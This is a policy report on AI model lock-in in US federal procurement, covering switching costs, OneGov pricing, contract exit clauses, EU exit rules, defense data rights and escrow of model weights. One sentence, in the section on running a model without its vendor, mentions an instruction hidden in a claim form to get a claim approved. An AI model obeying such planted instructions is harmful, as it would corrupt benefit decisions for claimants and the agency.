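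Most of the cost of replacing the search index is staff time, not computing. The index stores embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage, and the search finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Embeddings from two different models are not comparable, so an agency that changes models has to convert its whole library again. If the library has 5 million pages of 500 tokens each and conversion costs 13 cents per million tokens, the computing bill is only $325. Nearly all of the $100,000 pays for staff to check that the search still finds the right rules. An agency that kept only the embeddings would have a much harder time, because it would have no original text to convert.

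With a fine-tuned model, the agency can usually take its training examples to a new vendor but not the adjusted weights. Agent tools are becoming easier to move because several vendors now support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to software and data. But two models may still not use the same tool equally well, and the standard doesn't cover features that run only on one vendor's servers.

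Security authorizations, habits and bundling make any cloud service hard to leave. A chat product can be especially hard to leave because it accumulates a user's projects and past conversations. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, said she would "weep" if she had to destroy her Claude account, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. Google's OneGov offer bundles Gemini with a 20 percent discount on Google's cloud services and builds on an earlier 71 percent discount on Workspace, its office software (Will (2026), *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

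### Cheap entry and later high prices

Economists have studied switching costs since the 1980s. In *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (1995), Paul Klemperer described how sellers must choose between a low price, which attracts new customers who will be valuable later, and a high price, which earns more from existing customers who can't easily leave. Joseph Farrell and Klemperer reviewed the research in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) and called one common outcome "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing, in which sellers charge little to attract customers and more once they are locked in.

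A simple calculation gives the most a vendor could charge above an equally good rival before the agency would gain by leaving:

$$m = \frac{S\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

Here *S* is the switching cost, *n* is the number of years the agency looks ahead, *r* is the discount rate (how much less a payment counts if made a year later) and *m* is the yearly premium. With a switching cost of $3 million, three years and a rate of 5 percent, the premium is about $1.1 million a year. If the agency pays at the end of each year, the three premiums are worth about $1.05 million, $1.00 million and $0.95 million today, which adds up to the $3 million switching cost. The benefits agency handles about a million claims a year, so it would overpay by roughly a dollar per claim.

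An agency that budgets one year at a time is easier to overcharge. Over a five-year horizon, the maximum premium falls to about $690,000 a year. An official who looks only at next year's budget would accept $3.15 million, because the agency pays the whole cost of moving that year and gets most of the savings later.

The $1.1 million is the maximum premium. The vendor doesn't know the agency's exact switching cost, and a rival can offer to pay part of it. If a rival contributed $1 million, the maximum would fall to about $730,000.

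A vendor can make the same calculation before its first sale. Suppose it gives the agency a free year and expects to collect the full premium for the next three. Those payments are worth about $2.9 million at the start, so the vendor could lose that much in the free year and still break even. If several vendors compete this way, early discounts may offset what the agency later overpays. Farrell and Klemperer accept that such competition can sometimes work as well as ordinary competition, but they think it more often weakens competition and favors established companies. The agency also has a practical problem because the official whose budget benefits from the free year is not the one who has to pay the premium years later.

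### OneGov prices after the first year

The OneGov offers fit the first half of this pattern well. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1, and other vendors made similar offers. The Federal Acquisition Regulation warns about "buying-in", where a company bids below its expected costs, hoping to recover the loss through overpriced changes or follow-on contracts. Its main remedy is for the government to get a price commitment covering as much of the program as practical.

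GSA had a reasonable case for the cheap deals. Laura Stanton, then the acting head of its purchasing service, said agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. She also argued that the government gains bargaining power by buying as a single customer. Tillipman thought the steep discounts had already used up that power, and that agencies should have secured their later terms while they could still walk away.

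| Product | First price per agency | After the first term | Current offer ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 | No license fee; 50 percent off tokens | December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | One-month extension, then 40 percent off tokens | January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 | Two extensions at the same price | February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 | Still at $0.42 | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 | Still at $0.25 | March 2027 |

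Costs rose sharply for heavy users of ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees who each use $10 worth of tokens a month at list prices. It used to pay $1 for ChatGPT and now pays $600,000 a year. The same list-price usage of Claude would cost it $720,000. Costs could rise sharply again in 2029. The agreement waives the normal license fee, which OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) gives as $15 per user per month. If the agreement ended with nothing to replace it, the agency would owe $1.2 million a year for tokens and $1.8 million a year for licenses.

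These prices are not yet evidence of the "ripoff" in "bargain-then-ripoff". A dollar couldn't cover the vendors' costs, so some increase was inevitable, and the government still pays less than an ordinary customer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's new deals have no minimum purchase, so an agency can move half its work elsewhere without paying for unused licenses. Because OneGov offers all agencies the same terms, a vendor that wants to attract new agencies can't easily charge dependent agencies more. A better test will come at the end of 2028, when GSA has to renegotiate both deals around the time of a presidential transition.

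Agencies also accepted the first offers without knowing the next price. Before the offers expired, the distributor Carahsoft wrote that Gemini customers would have to renew at a per-user price. Google instead extended the 47-cent price twice. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected vendors to base renewal prices on usage during the cheap period. Usage figures would make prices easier to justify, but vendors can also use them to see which customers depend on them most.

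GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion, or $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access. The saving is that large only if agencies would otherwise have bought the tools for nearly everyone at a much higher price.

The clearest sign of dependence so far comes from the Department of Health and Human Services. On October 19, with its $1 deal about to end, the department announced a temporary, noncompetitive award to Anthropic. Alder (2026), in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, reports that the department wanted "continuity of the existing Claude deployment" and said only Claude could meet its needs. Those needs included chat, drafting and summarizing, which every major vendor offers. Tillipman called the notice an apparent admission of dependence and doubted that it justified skipping competition.

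In March, during the ban on Anthropic, the same department had told its staff to identify alternatives to Claude. One of its agencies, the Food and Drug Administration, began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini. The department can therefore replace Claude when it has to, but keeping it was easier. It plans to hold a competition that could select several vendors, and the prices it is offered then will show whether the temporary award weakened its bargaining position.

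### Lessons from cloud computing

Agencies have used cloud services for longer than frontier AI models, so the later stages of lock-in have had more time to appear there. GAO warned agencies about lock-in as early as 2012. For *Cloud Computing* (2024), GAO interviewed officials at six randomly selected agencies about restrictive software licenses, and five of the agencies had encountered them. The licenses had raised costs at four agencies. Three had to buy the same licenses again to use their software in the cloud, and two paid extra fees to run it on another company's cloud.

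Three agencies said a vendor had required or encouraged them to use its cloud. A contractor moved one agency's data into a vendor's cloud and, when the contract ended, made the agency pay to regain ownership of the data. The benefits agency faces the same risk with its integrator, even if the model's vendor behaves well.

None of the six agencies had complete guidance on managing these restrictions or had fully assigned responsibility for it. GAO counted agencies rather than dollars, and its sample was too small to show how common the problem is across government. According to GAO, an earlier review of the Defense Department found that restrictive licenses affected all three components it examined but only two of six projects.

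ProPublica compares the OneGov deals with an offer Microsoft made in 2021, when it pledged $150 million in technical services to help the government improve its security and offered agencies a "free" security upgrade. Former Microsoft employees told ProPublica in 2024 that the company expected agencies to pay for the upgrade after the free period because replacing it would be expensive.

The Defense Department tried to buy most of its cloud services from one company. In October 2019 it awarded Microsoft the JEDI contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, after arguing that using several providers would be slower and more complicated to manage. Amazon sued, a judge halted work in February 2020, and the department canceled the contract in July 2021. Its successor, JWCC, went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. The four companies can compete for each order under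 a shared ceiling of $9 billion.

JWCC gives a military office more choice before it places an order, but it doesn't make a finished system easier to move. Once an office has built on Amazon's cloud, switching to Google's or Oracle's is about as hard as it was before JWCC. The same thing can happen with models. The department signed agreements with four AI vendors in July 2025, but GenAI.mil offered only Gemini for about its first eight months, while hundreds of thousands of people were getting used to working with it.

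Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the whole cloud market, which City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful” cloud dominance* put at £10.5 billion. Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40 percent of customer spending. In its final report, published in July 2025, the CMA found that fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider each year. It criticized egress fees, which providers charge customers for moving data out, and found that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much more for some of its key software than it charged customers on its own cloud.

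According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the regulator got Amazon and Microsoft to agree to waive the fees for at least 180 days for British customers who are switching, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds at once. The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing and decided to open an investigation of the company's business software in May 2026.

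For AI customers, licensing probably matters more than fees for moving data. If each of the benefits agency's claims is a 2-megabyte scan, a year of claims comes to about 2,100 gigabytes. At a typical list price of 9 cents a gigabyte, the agency could move them all for under $200. But an agency that already uses Microsoft's office software may find the AI assistant built into it much easier to adopt than a rival's. The CMA said that some rivals had complained of limits on connecting their products to Microsoft's software.

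### How easily customers swap models

There is a good argument that AI lock-in is modest. A model takes text or an image and returns text, and many vendors accept requests in nearly the same format. When the government banned Anthropic, the Treasury Department removed Claude by the end of the next week. A contractor's programmers can also use AI to do much of the conversion. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching clouds at least somewhat.

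Survey evidence partly supports this view. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, surveyed companies that build on language models. It found that 11 percent had changed vendors in the past year, far more than the CMA's figure for cloud customers, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable. Another 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same vendor. Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50 percent in 2023 to 25 percent. Many customers may therefore be choosing a different vendor for new projects while keeping existing projects with their current vendor.

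Frequent model retirements also reduce the advantage of staying. When a model is retired, the benefits agency has to retest its instructions and retrain its fine-tuned model even if it moves to the same vendor's next release. Suppose it would need $700,000 of the work on instructions and all $250,000 of the fine-tuning either way. Leaving then costs only $2.05 million more than staying, and the largest premium the vendor could charge falls from $1.1 million a year to about $750,000. An agency should therefore invite competing offers when its vendor announces a retirement, or earlier if it can predict the date.

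This argument is strongest for general chat and drafting, where a somewhat different answer usually does little harm. It is weaker for a system that sorts disability claims, because the agency must show that the new model treats claimants at least as well as the old one. We also can't tell from the speed of the Treasury's removal how much work its staff lost. The health department's notice concerned the kind of service that should be easiest to replace, which suggests that habits and paperwork can make it hard for a customer to switch even when the technology doesn't.

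### Buying several models through one gateway

A gateway is a service that gives customers access to several vendors' models through one account and one technical connection. Cloud providers run commercial gateways, and GSA runs USAi for federal agencies. To try another model on a gateway, the benefits agency may only need to change the model name in its request. It can keep the same bill and login, and much of the security work carries over.

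Even with a gateway, the agency would have to rewrite and retest its instructions, retrain any fine-tuned model and, if it changes embedding models, rebuild its search index. The gateway may also leave out features that only one vendor offers, or convert them into a common form that works less well. If the agency avoids such features, it can move more easily but may get worse results in the meantime.

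Suppose the gateway cuts the cost of a new security authorization from $500,000 to $50,000 and the cost of reconnecting tools from $350,000 to $200,000. The total switching cost falls from $3 million to $2.4 million, and the maximum yearly premium falls by about $220,000. If the gateway costs more than that each year, bargaining power alone can't justify it. It may still be worth the price if the agency has already tested a second model, because the agency could then switch to that model during an outage.

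An agency can also become locked in to a gateway, because its logs, access rules, spending limits and staff training may come to depend on it. USAi was free when it launched in August 2025 and began charging about a year later. FedScoop reports that GSA's Ryan Palmer is standardizing the platform's telemetry (its records of how the system runs). That could make problems easier to compare across models, but an agency that keeps its only copy of those records in USAi would have another reason to stay.

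Whoever controls the gateway also decides which models are on it. GSA removed every Anthropic model from USAi on the day of the president's order, so an agency that reached Claude only through USAi could not choose to keep it. The owner of a commercial gateway may also sell its own models and cloud services and could favor them in price or convenience. An agency can limit these risks by keeping its instructions, test cases and logs outside the gateway and by regularly running some of its work through a direct connection to a vendor. If the benefits agency sent 2 percent of its claims this way, that would be 400 a week, enough to notice quickly if the direct connection stopped working.

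## Ending a contract and moving to another vendor

An agency that wants to leave a supplier should end the contract only after it has moved its work to a new system. Termination can stop the service on the day of the notice, and it can trigger the supplier's duty to delete the agency's data before the agency has copied it or tested a replacement. It is safer to suspend the harmful uses first, then secure an extension, export the data, test the new system and move the work. The agency can then end the old contract, and the old supplier can delete the data it holds.

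### Suspension and termination

Suspension is the mildest step because it leaves the contract in place. The GSA clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, so the benefits agency could stop the system from flagging fraud today and export its records next month. If the agency pays by the token, its bill falls as soon as it stops sending claims. It may still owe a fixed subscription fee unless the order provides otherwise.

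The government can also terminate a contract for convenience, which means ending it without showing that the contractor did anything wrong. Few private customers have this right. Courts will generally intervene only if officials acted in bad faith or abused their discretion. Under the standard commercial clause, the government owes the contractor a share of the price proportional to the work done, plus reasonable charges that the contractor can show resulted from the termination. If the benefits agency agrees to pay $1.2 million for a year of service and leaves after five months, it owes $500,000 plus those charges.

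For custom, noncommercial work at a fixed price, the contractor usually submits a settlement proposal based on its costs, plus a profit on completed work. The government can audit the figures. The commercial method is quicker, but it gives the agency no right to audit the contractor's records, so the agency has less evidence for disputing the charges.

An agency can terminate a contract for cause only if the contractor breaches it or fails to give adequate assurance of future performance. Unless the problem is late delivery, the contracting officer normally has to give the contractor a chance to fix it first. After termination, the government owes nothing for services it hasn't accepted, and it can buy a replacement elsewhere and charge the contractor the extra cost. If a court later finds there was no good cause, the termination counts as one for convenience, so the agency has to pay the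 contractor but doesn't have to take it back.

These rights bind the company that signed the contract, which may not be the vendor that runs the model. Suppose the benefits agency's integrator has promised to buy $600,000 of tokens from the vendor over a year, and the agency leaves halfway through. The integrator might claim the unused $300,000 as a termination charge. The commercial clause excludes costs that the contractor could reasonably have avoided, so the integrator would have to explain why it couldn't use the tokens for other customers. The agency can reduce this risk by requiring the integrator to disclose such commitments before it makes them.

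The vendor can also end its agreement with the integrator. BSA told GSA that a contractor licensing another company's model can't guarantee that its own license will never be terminated. If the license were terminated, the agency wouldn't have a working model, though it might have a claim for money against the integrator.

Military offices may find it even harder to hold the vendor to contract clauses. Section 1824 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 will stop the Defense Department from requiring a clause in commercial subcontracts unless the clause is on an official list. BSA notes that the limit doesn't bind GSA and takes effect only when the department publishes the list.

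### Keeping the service running during a handover

The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long had a clause for handovers, 52.237-3, Continuity of Services. In its traditional wording, if the contracting officer asks in writing, the contractor must provide up to 90 days of "phase-in, phase-out" services after the contract expires. The contractor must negotiate a transition plan with its successor, train the successor's staff and keep enough experienced people on the job. The government pays the contractor's reasonable costs and a proportionate profit.

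This clause was written for services that depend mainly on people, such as running a help desk. It would help the benefits agency keep the engineers who know why each line of the instructions is there. But it doesn't expressly require the contractor to keep its account with the AI vendor open, and the engineers couldn't run the model without that account. The clause also refers to a contract that "expires", so a contractor could argue that it doesn't apply after a termination. An order should cover both expiration and termination, and require the contractor to keep the vendor account active until the handover ends.

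Contracting officers also need to check which version of the FAR part on service contracts applies. The FAR Council reissued that part and 13 others as model text in September 2025, according to a notice from HHS, the health department. Agencies adopt the new text one part at a time, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. The safest course is to write the full handover duty into the order instead of citing a clause number.

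Ninety days is barely enough time to change models. The benefits agency's 64-day move to a newer model from the same vendor would fit, but a second round of testing and repair would take it five days past the limit. Moving to a different vendor could also require a new security authorization. The agency should therefore include a second standard term that lets it extend services for up to six months at the contract's existing rates, an option it must exercise before the contract expires.

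### Exporting the agency's data

GSA's March draft required the contractor to provide tools for exporting all government data in open, machine-readable formats such as JSON. The data included conversation histories, uploaded documents and custom knowledge bases. Letson and colleagues found the portability terms largely unchanged in the June draft.

The March draft also required exports to preserve the relationships within the data, which matters more than the file format. The benefits agency's export should link each scanned claim to the model's answer, any correction by a caseworker, the model name and the date. If the contractor delivers a folder of scans and a separate list of answers, with no claim numbers connecting the two, the agency has all its data but can't use it to test a replacement. The only convincing way to check the export is to load it into a system the contractor doesn't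 control and try to reconstruct several hundred claims.

The export should also include instructions. Rewriting them was the largest part of the agency's switching cost, and a new contractor can work faster if it can see the old ones. The March draft counted system prompts submitted on the government's behalf as government data, even if the integrator wrote them.

The final clause may leave gaps in what the agency can take to another vendor. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA broadened "Background Data" to cover proprietary material that a contractor developed independently of the contract, and excluded it from the outputs that count as government data. This protects a company's existing products, but if an integrator built the agency's search tool on its own commercial library of medical terms, it can keep the library, and the exported tool may work badly.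 The agency should ask for a list of such components before it signs, so that it knows what it would have to replace.

### A fine-tuned model the agency owns but may lose

Under the March draft, the government would own "custom developments", which included the results of fine-tuning. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* concluded that a model customized under the contract would belong to the government, while the contractor or vendor would keep the base model.

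An agency may own a fine-tuned model and still be unable to take it to another vendor. The June draft added that a contractor need not disclose model weights, as Crowell & Moring noted. Zava reports that the final clause requires the contractor to permanently delete custom developments when the contract closes, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches" and all backups. If the contractor won't release the weights, the agency can't get a copy of the model it owns, and the contractor must by default delete it.

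Vendors have a good reason to refuse. Fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, so handing over the result would reveal most of what the vendor knows about building the base model. But some methods keep the agency's part separate. In low-rank adaptation, the vendor leaves a table of original weights, *W*, unchanged and trains two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds to the original:

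$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, together they contain about 131,000, or 0.8 percent as many. The vendor could hand over *B* and *A* without revealing *W*. But *B* and *A* are corrections to one particular base model and would be useless with another company's.

The final clause lets the agency postpone the loss, because deletion applies "unless otherwise directed in writing". The agency should send that direction before the contract ends and give it an expiry date, since the stored weights may reveal details of claimants' records. The direction preserves only the weights file and doesn't require the vendor to keep running the model.

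The agency can save much of what the fine-tuned model learned. It should keep the training examples and settings, then run the model on a large set of past claims and record the answers. A new vendor could train its model on those answers, but the new model would copy the old one's mistakes. If the old model is 95 percent accurate, 100,000 saved answers will include about 5,000 wrong ones. To find them, caseworkers could start by checking the claims on which the two models disagree. Vendors' terms often forbid customers from using a model's outputs to build competing products. A claims sorter hardly competes with Claude or ChatGPT, but the agency should still get written permission.

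The final clause also requires the contractor to document the deletion in writing, whereas GSA's March draft required it to certify the deletion. GSA may have made the change because the GSAR rules in Koses bar it from requiring certifications unless a statute allows them. The record should list the fine-tuned weights, search indexes and backups separately, with a deletion date for each. The agency can also send a request to the fine-tuned model after that date. An error would show that the vendor no longer serves the model, but not that every copy is gone.

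### The cap on decommissioning costs

If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor may owe the cost of shutting the system down. Will reports that the final clause caps this liability at 25 percent of the affected task or delivery order. GSA had left the percentage blank in June.

Suppose the benefits agency's order is worth $4 million. The cap would be $1 million, a third of the $3 million the agency would need to change vendors. If the agency had bought the model through a separate $400,000 order, and only that order were affected, the cap would be $100,000. The agency could recover even less, because the March draft didn't define decommissioning costs, and most of the $3 million would go toward setting up the new system rather than dismantling the old one.

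Both drafts also tied liability for decommissioning costs to the "unbiased AI principles", so a contractor that lost claimants' records would not have owed those costs under that provision, though the agency would still have had its ordinary remedies. An agency that wants the contractor to help pay exit costs after any serious failure should say so in its order. It should also state that the cap doesn't limit the contractor's separate liability for the extra price of a replacement.

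### Industry objections

BSA objected mainly to the ownership terms. It gave the example of a company that improves fraud detection for all its customers, makes small adjustments for one agency, and then fears losing the right to sell its own feature. PSC also asked GSA to narrow the ownership terms.

BSA's concern about shared features is fair, but its solution would go too far. It asked GSA to exclude any customization that a contractor makes generally available or "could make generally available". The benefits agency's contractor could offer its disability-claim instructions to state governments, so the agency might own none of the work it paid for. BSA also said that standard commercial practice is to license custom work to the customer for the contract term. Such a license would end just when the agency needed to give the work to another vendor. A permanent license to use and transfer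 the work would meet the agency's needs and still let the contractor sell it to others.

BSA's complaint about operational data was stronger. The June draft counted many logs and records of system activity as government data, and BSA warned that companies might have to rebuild shared services to separate, export and delete them. GSA responded by excluding technical system-level information from the final definition of outputs. The agency loses little from this exclusion if it lists in its order the few log fields it needs for appeals.

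Companies also said they couldn't delete everything on request, because security rules, lawsuits and backup schedules require them to keep some records. An agency could accept a fixed expiry date for backups and a written list of anything the contractor must retain. BSA also argued that nobody can remove individual records from a trained model. That is a serious problem if a vendor has trained its commercial model on government data in breach of the clause. The agency's own fine-tuned model is easier to handle because the vendor can delete the whole model.

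GSA's March draft banned proprietary technologies that "create vendor dependencies", which was too broad because, read literally, it would rule out nearly every closed model. A requirement to export the agency's records is much easier to meet. BSA complained that most of the clause's requirements concern things only the model's developer controls, but acknowledged that portability was an exception.

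### Exit rules in the European Union

Two EU laws set firmer rules. Since September 2025, the Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to plan their exit from critical technology suppliers.

| | US federal terms | EU Data Act | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
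| Who has the main duty | The contractor | The cloud provider | The financial firm |
| Time to move | Up to 90 days after expiry, if the contract includes the continuity clause | At most two months' notice, then normally 30 days | An adequate transition period set in the contract |
| Time to retrieve data afterward | No minimum in GSA's March draft | At least 30 days | No fixed period |
| Cost of switching help | The agency pays reasonable handover costs | No more than the provider's direct costs; free from January 12, 2027 | Set by the contract |
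| Tested exit plan | Not required by these terms | Not required | Required for critical or important functions |

Both the provider and the customer can extend the Data Act's 30-day transition period. A provider that finds 30 days technically unfeasible must explain why within 14 working days and can take up to seven months. The customer can extend the period once, for as long as it considers appropriate. The provider must keep the service running throughout. If a second round of repairs ran past the deadline, a European benefits agency could therefore extend the transition, while an American agency would need to have negotiated an option to extend in advance.

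The Data Act also orders the steps better than the GSA clause does, because the provider erases the customer's data only after the retrieval period, or later if the parties agree. A similar rule would give an agency more time to retrieve its training examples. But the right to export excludes material protected by the provider's trade secrets or intellectual property, so it probably doesn't cover fine-tuned weights.

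The Act covers services that provide on-demand access to shared computing, which probably includes most hosted models. As in the United States, the rights belong to whoever holds the contract, so if an integrator has the account with the AI vendor, the integrator holds the rights. The ban on switching charges doesn't cover services built mainly for one customer, such as a custom claims system. Even where the ban applies, a provider can still charge an early termination penalty, which could make switching expensive.

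In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening these rules for customized services and smaller providers under contracts signed on or before September 12, 2025. An agency with a contract signed by that date should check the text in force before relying on the 30 days. The same package would change how banks report incidents under DORA, but not their duty to have exit plans.

Article 28 of DORA requires a bank to be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business or harming service to its customers. The bank must identify alternatives, write a transition plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. A more detailed EU regulation requires the plan to be realistic, with a schedule that fits the contract's termination terms. For example, a plan that needs six months would not meet this requirement if the contract allows only three.

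DORA doesn't set a length for the transition or define a sufficient test. A bank could just talk through the plan in a meeting and learn very little about whether another model can do the work. Still, a supervisor can ask to see the plan and the test results. An American agency could adopt the practice without a new law, starting with the systems that would harm the most people if they stopped.

### An exit checklist for the benefits agency

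1. Before signing, put the export list, the 90-day handover and the six-month extension in the schedule of supplies and services. Require the integrator to keep its vendor account open throughout.
2. Once a year, load a full export into an outside system and run one day's 4,000 claims through another vendor's model. Record how long it takes.
3. When a serious problem appears, suspend the affected use but don't terminate the contract yet.
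4. Send a written direction to hold deletion of the fine-tuned model, logs and indexes, with an expiry date.
5. Exercise the extension before the contract's last day.
6. Export the records and check that they load correctly. Save the fine-tuned model's answers on past claims.
7. Move claims to the new system in stages, keeping the old one available until the new one has passed its tests on live work.
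8. Confirm that staff can read the logs for every open appeal. Then end the contract, lift the hold and collect the deletion record.

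## Rights to keep running a model without its vendor

The vendor keeps the old model even after a well-planned exit. An agency that can't find an acceptable replacement in time might want to run the old model itself, or pay another company to run it. The agency would need a copy of the weights, a license to use them, and nearly everything else the vendor supplies.

### What running a model takes

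Suppose the benefits agency's model has a trillion weights stored in one byte each, or 1,000 gigabytes in total. Eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each can hold it, with 128 gigabytes left for work in progress. As with dedicated capacity from the vendor, two copies would cost about $420,000 a year. Vendors rarely publish the size of their frontier models, so the real cost could be much higher or lower.

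The agency would also need the serving software, which turns scanned forms into numbers, spreads the model across the chips and handles many claims at once. A fault in this software can degrade a good model's answers, as OpenAI's image-encoding bug did. The software may also work only on certain chips. Google runs Gemini largely on chips it designs, so another operator might have to adapt the software to run the model on Nvidia's.

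Safety filters are often separate models with their own weights. Without them, the system might refuse fewer legitimate claims, but it might also miss an instruction hidden in a form to approve a claim. The agency would need documentation of all these parts and people who understand it. Round-the-clock cover takes at least about five engineers, who would cost $1 million a year at $200,000 each, more than twice the cost of the chips. Together, the chips and engineers would cost about $1.4 million a year, or $1.37 per claim. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models, but that promise does not give customers any of the things they would need to run one.

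### Rights in defense contracts

The armed forces have faced a similar problem for decades, because they need drawings, manuals and software to repair aircraft and ships without the manufacturer. The contractor normally owns this material, and the government gets a license to use it, known as data rights. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains that the scope of the license generally depends on who paid for development.

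| Tier | Who usually paid | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government | Use, change and share the material for any purpose |
| Government-purpose rights | Both | Use it and give it to other companies for government work, but not for their commercial business |
| Limited rights (technical data) or restricted rights (software) | The contractor | Use it mostly within the government; run software on one computer at a time and keep backups |
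| Commercial license | The company, for a product it sells to the public | Only what the license allows |

Government-purpose rights usually become unlimited after five years. The parties can also negotiate a license that fits none of these tiers.

Federal law makes an exception for the data needed to install, operate and maintain equipment and to train its users. The government gets unlimited rights in that data, whoever paid for it, unless it is "detailed manufacturing or process data". Contractors and officials often disagree about whether a document counts as such data, because some repairs require manufacturing details.

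A right to use data is also useless if the contract doesn't require the contractor to deliver it. An F-35 official told GAO that the data the program formally receives is often out of date, so the program pays for access to the contractor's systems to see current data. An agency with a license to a model's weights but no copy of them would be in a worse position.

### What missing rights have cost

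GAO examined five weapon programs with known data-rights problems and found that all depended on single suppliers for maintenance. The Army tried and failed to get unlimited rights for the basic Stryker armored vehicle. In 2024 it gave the manufacturer a five-year technical support contract, worth about $534 million, without competition. The Navy spent more than a decade trying to buy the rights to some radio cables in its F/A-18 fighters. Mechanics took cables from grounded aircraft instead. On one warship, a repair contractor refused to replace a crane's hydraulic motor unless the manufacturer's representative was present, so the crew waited two and a half weeks.

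The problem extends beyond these five. In a Defense Department survey of more than 200 programs, half reported gaps in data or rights that hindered competition or in-house repair. Nearly half said contractors' asking price for the missing data or rights was not fair and reasonable.

The F-35 is the most expensive case. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) estimates that keeping the American fleet in service will cost $1.6 trillion over its lifetime. The share of time that the aircraft could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025. The Defense Department has begun a recovery plan that needs $13.7 billion more than it had budgeted through 2031. But according to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025*, the program office lacks the technical data that the military needs to repair the aircraft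 independently, and the plan doesn't address this.

Missing data explains only part of the F-35's decline. Spare parts are also scarce, and some suppliers can't make them fast enough. But the program could have planned for the data problem and was slow to deal with it. GAO recommended an intellectual property strategy in 2014, and the program released one in July 2025. Military Times (2026) reports that by March 2026 the Pentagon had carried out 14 of GAO's 46 recommendations on maintaining the aircraft.

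Two military programs got better access to technical data by asking for it while they still had purchases to offer. The Army gave bidders credit for offering more data rights when it chose a company to add a larger gun to the Stryker, and it got a complete technical package for that part. The Navy bought a full technical package for the F/A-18 together with its last batch of aircraft. For some of that data, the manufacturer has the first right to do new work, and the Navy can give the data to another company if the manufacturer refuses. An AI contract could similarly let another company run the model only if the vendor won't.

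### The right-to-repair bills

In 2025 the House and Senate each passed a version of a military "right to repair", which would have required contractors to supply the data needed for repairs. The White House supported it, according to Fox News, but congressional leaders dropped it from the final defense bill that December after closed-door talks. A consumer advocate told The Intercept (2025) that defense contractors had "pressed hard" for its removal. The final law instead directed the Pentagon to identify the data rights it lacks.

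GAO's evidence makes it hard to accept the earlier claim by ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, that the Senate's proposal was "a solution in search of a problem". ITIF's better argument is that companies investing their own money have less reason to develop technology for the military if they can't keep it, especially if they also sell it commercially.

The proposal returned in stronger form in 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) says both chambers' bills would presume that the government has government-purpose rights in everything a contractor delivers. A contractor that wanted tighter limits would need "clear and convincing evidence" that it was entitled to them. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 to 212. The Senate's bill did not reach the floor, but the committee's text could still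 go into negotiations with the House, according to a September explanation by POGO (2026), a government watchdog group.

The chamber argues that the department can already negotiate for any extra rights it needs, and prefers another House provision that would create a mediation body and an ombudsman. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, warned that many companies forced to choose between their intellectual property and defense work "will choose to protect their IP" (Breaking Defense (2026)). But negotiation has a poor record when a program waits until only one company can do the work. In late October, *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* still described the issue as contentious (Jovovic (2026)).

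Even if the Senate's version became law, it would probably not cover frontier models. The text quoted by Defense Daily covers software "delivered under a contract" for "noncommercial products". Most frontier models are commercial products, and a vendor that answers requests from its own servers does not deliver the software.

### Why frontier models fall in the weakest tier

Vendors developed their frontier models mainly with private money and sell them to the public, so the government gets them under a commercial license. It then has "only the rights specified in the license", according to DFARS's *227.7202-3 Rights in commercial computer software or commercial computer software documentation*, part of the Defense Department's procurement rules. A department that needs more rights has to negotiate for them. DFARS's *227.7202-1 Policy* also limits officials' power to demand technical information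 about commercial software that the company doesn't normally give its customers. For civilian agencies, the FAR similarly limits demands for data developed at private expense. Paying for fine-tuning changes little, because the vendor still owns the base model.

The Defense Department recognized the problem in an August 2025 guide to intellectual property in AI programs. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope describes the guide's aim as securing the rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade an AI system throughout its life. He notes that rights to operating and maintenance data don't normally extend to upgrades. This matters more for a model than for hardware such as a cable, because fixing a model's behavior often means retraining it. The "any lawful use" term that the department demanded from Anthropic would not have given the department the means to retrain Claude or keep running it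 after the contract ended.

### Escrow of model weights

In an escrow arrangement, the vendor deposits the model's weights with a third party, which releases them to the agency if a stated event occurs. Businesses have long used escrow for software source code. There seems to be no public example of a government contract that does the same with a frontier model's weights. Microsoft's plan to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland is similar, but it covers cloud software.

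The hardest part to negotiate is the list of release events.

- Bankruptcy is the easiest event for both sides to accept. American bankruptcy law lets a customer keep using intellectual property it has licensed, even if the bankrupt company wants to cancel the license. A contract for a hosted service may include no license to run the model, so the escrow agreement has to grant one.
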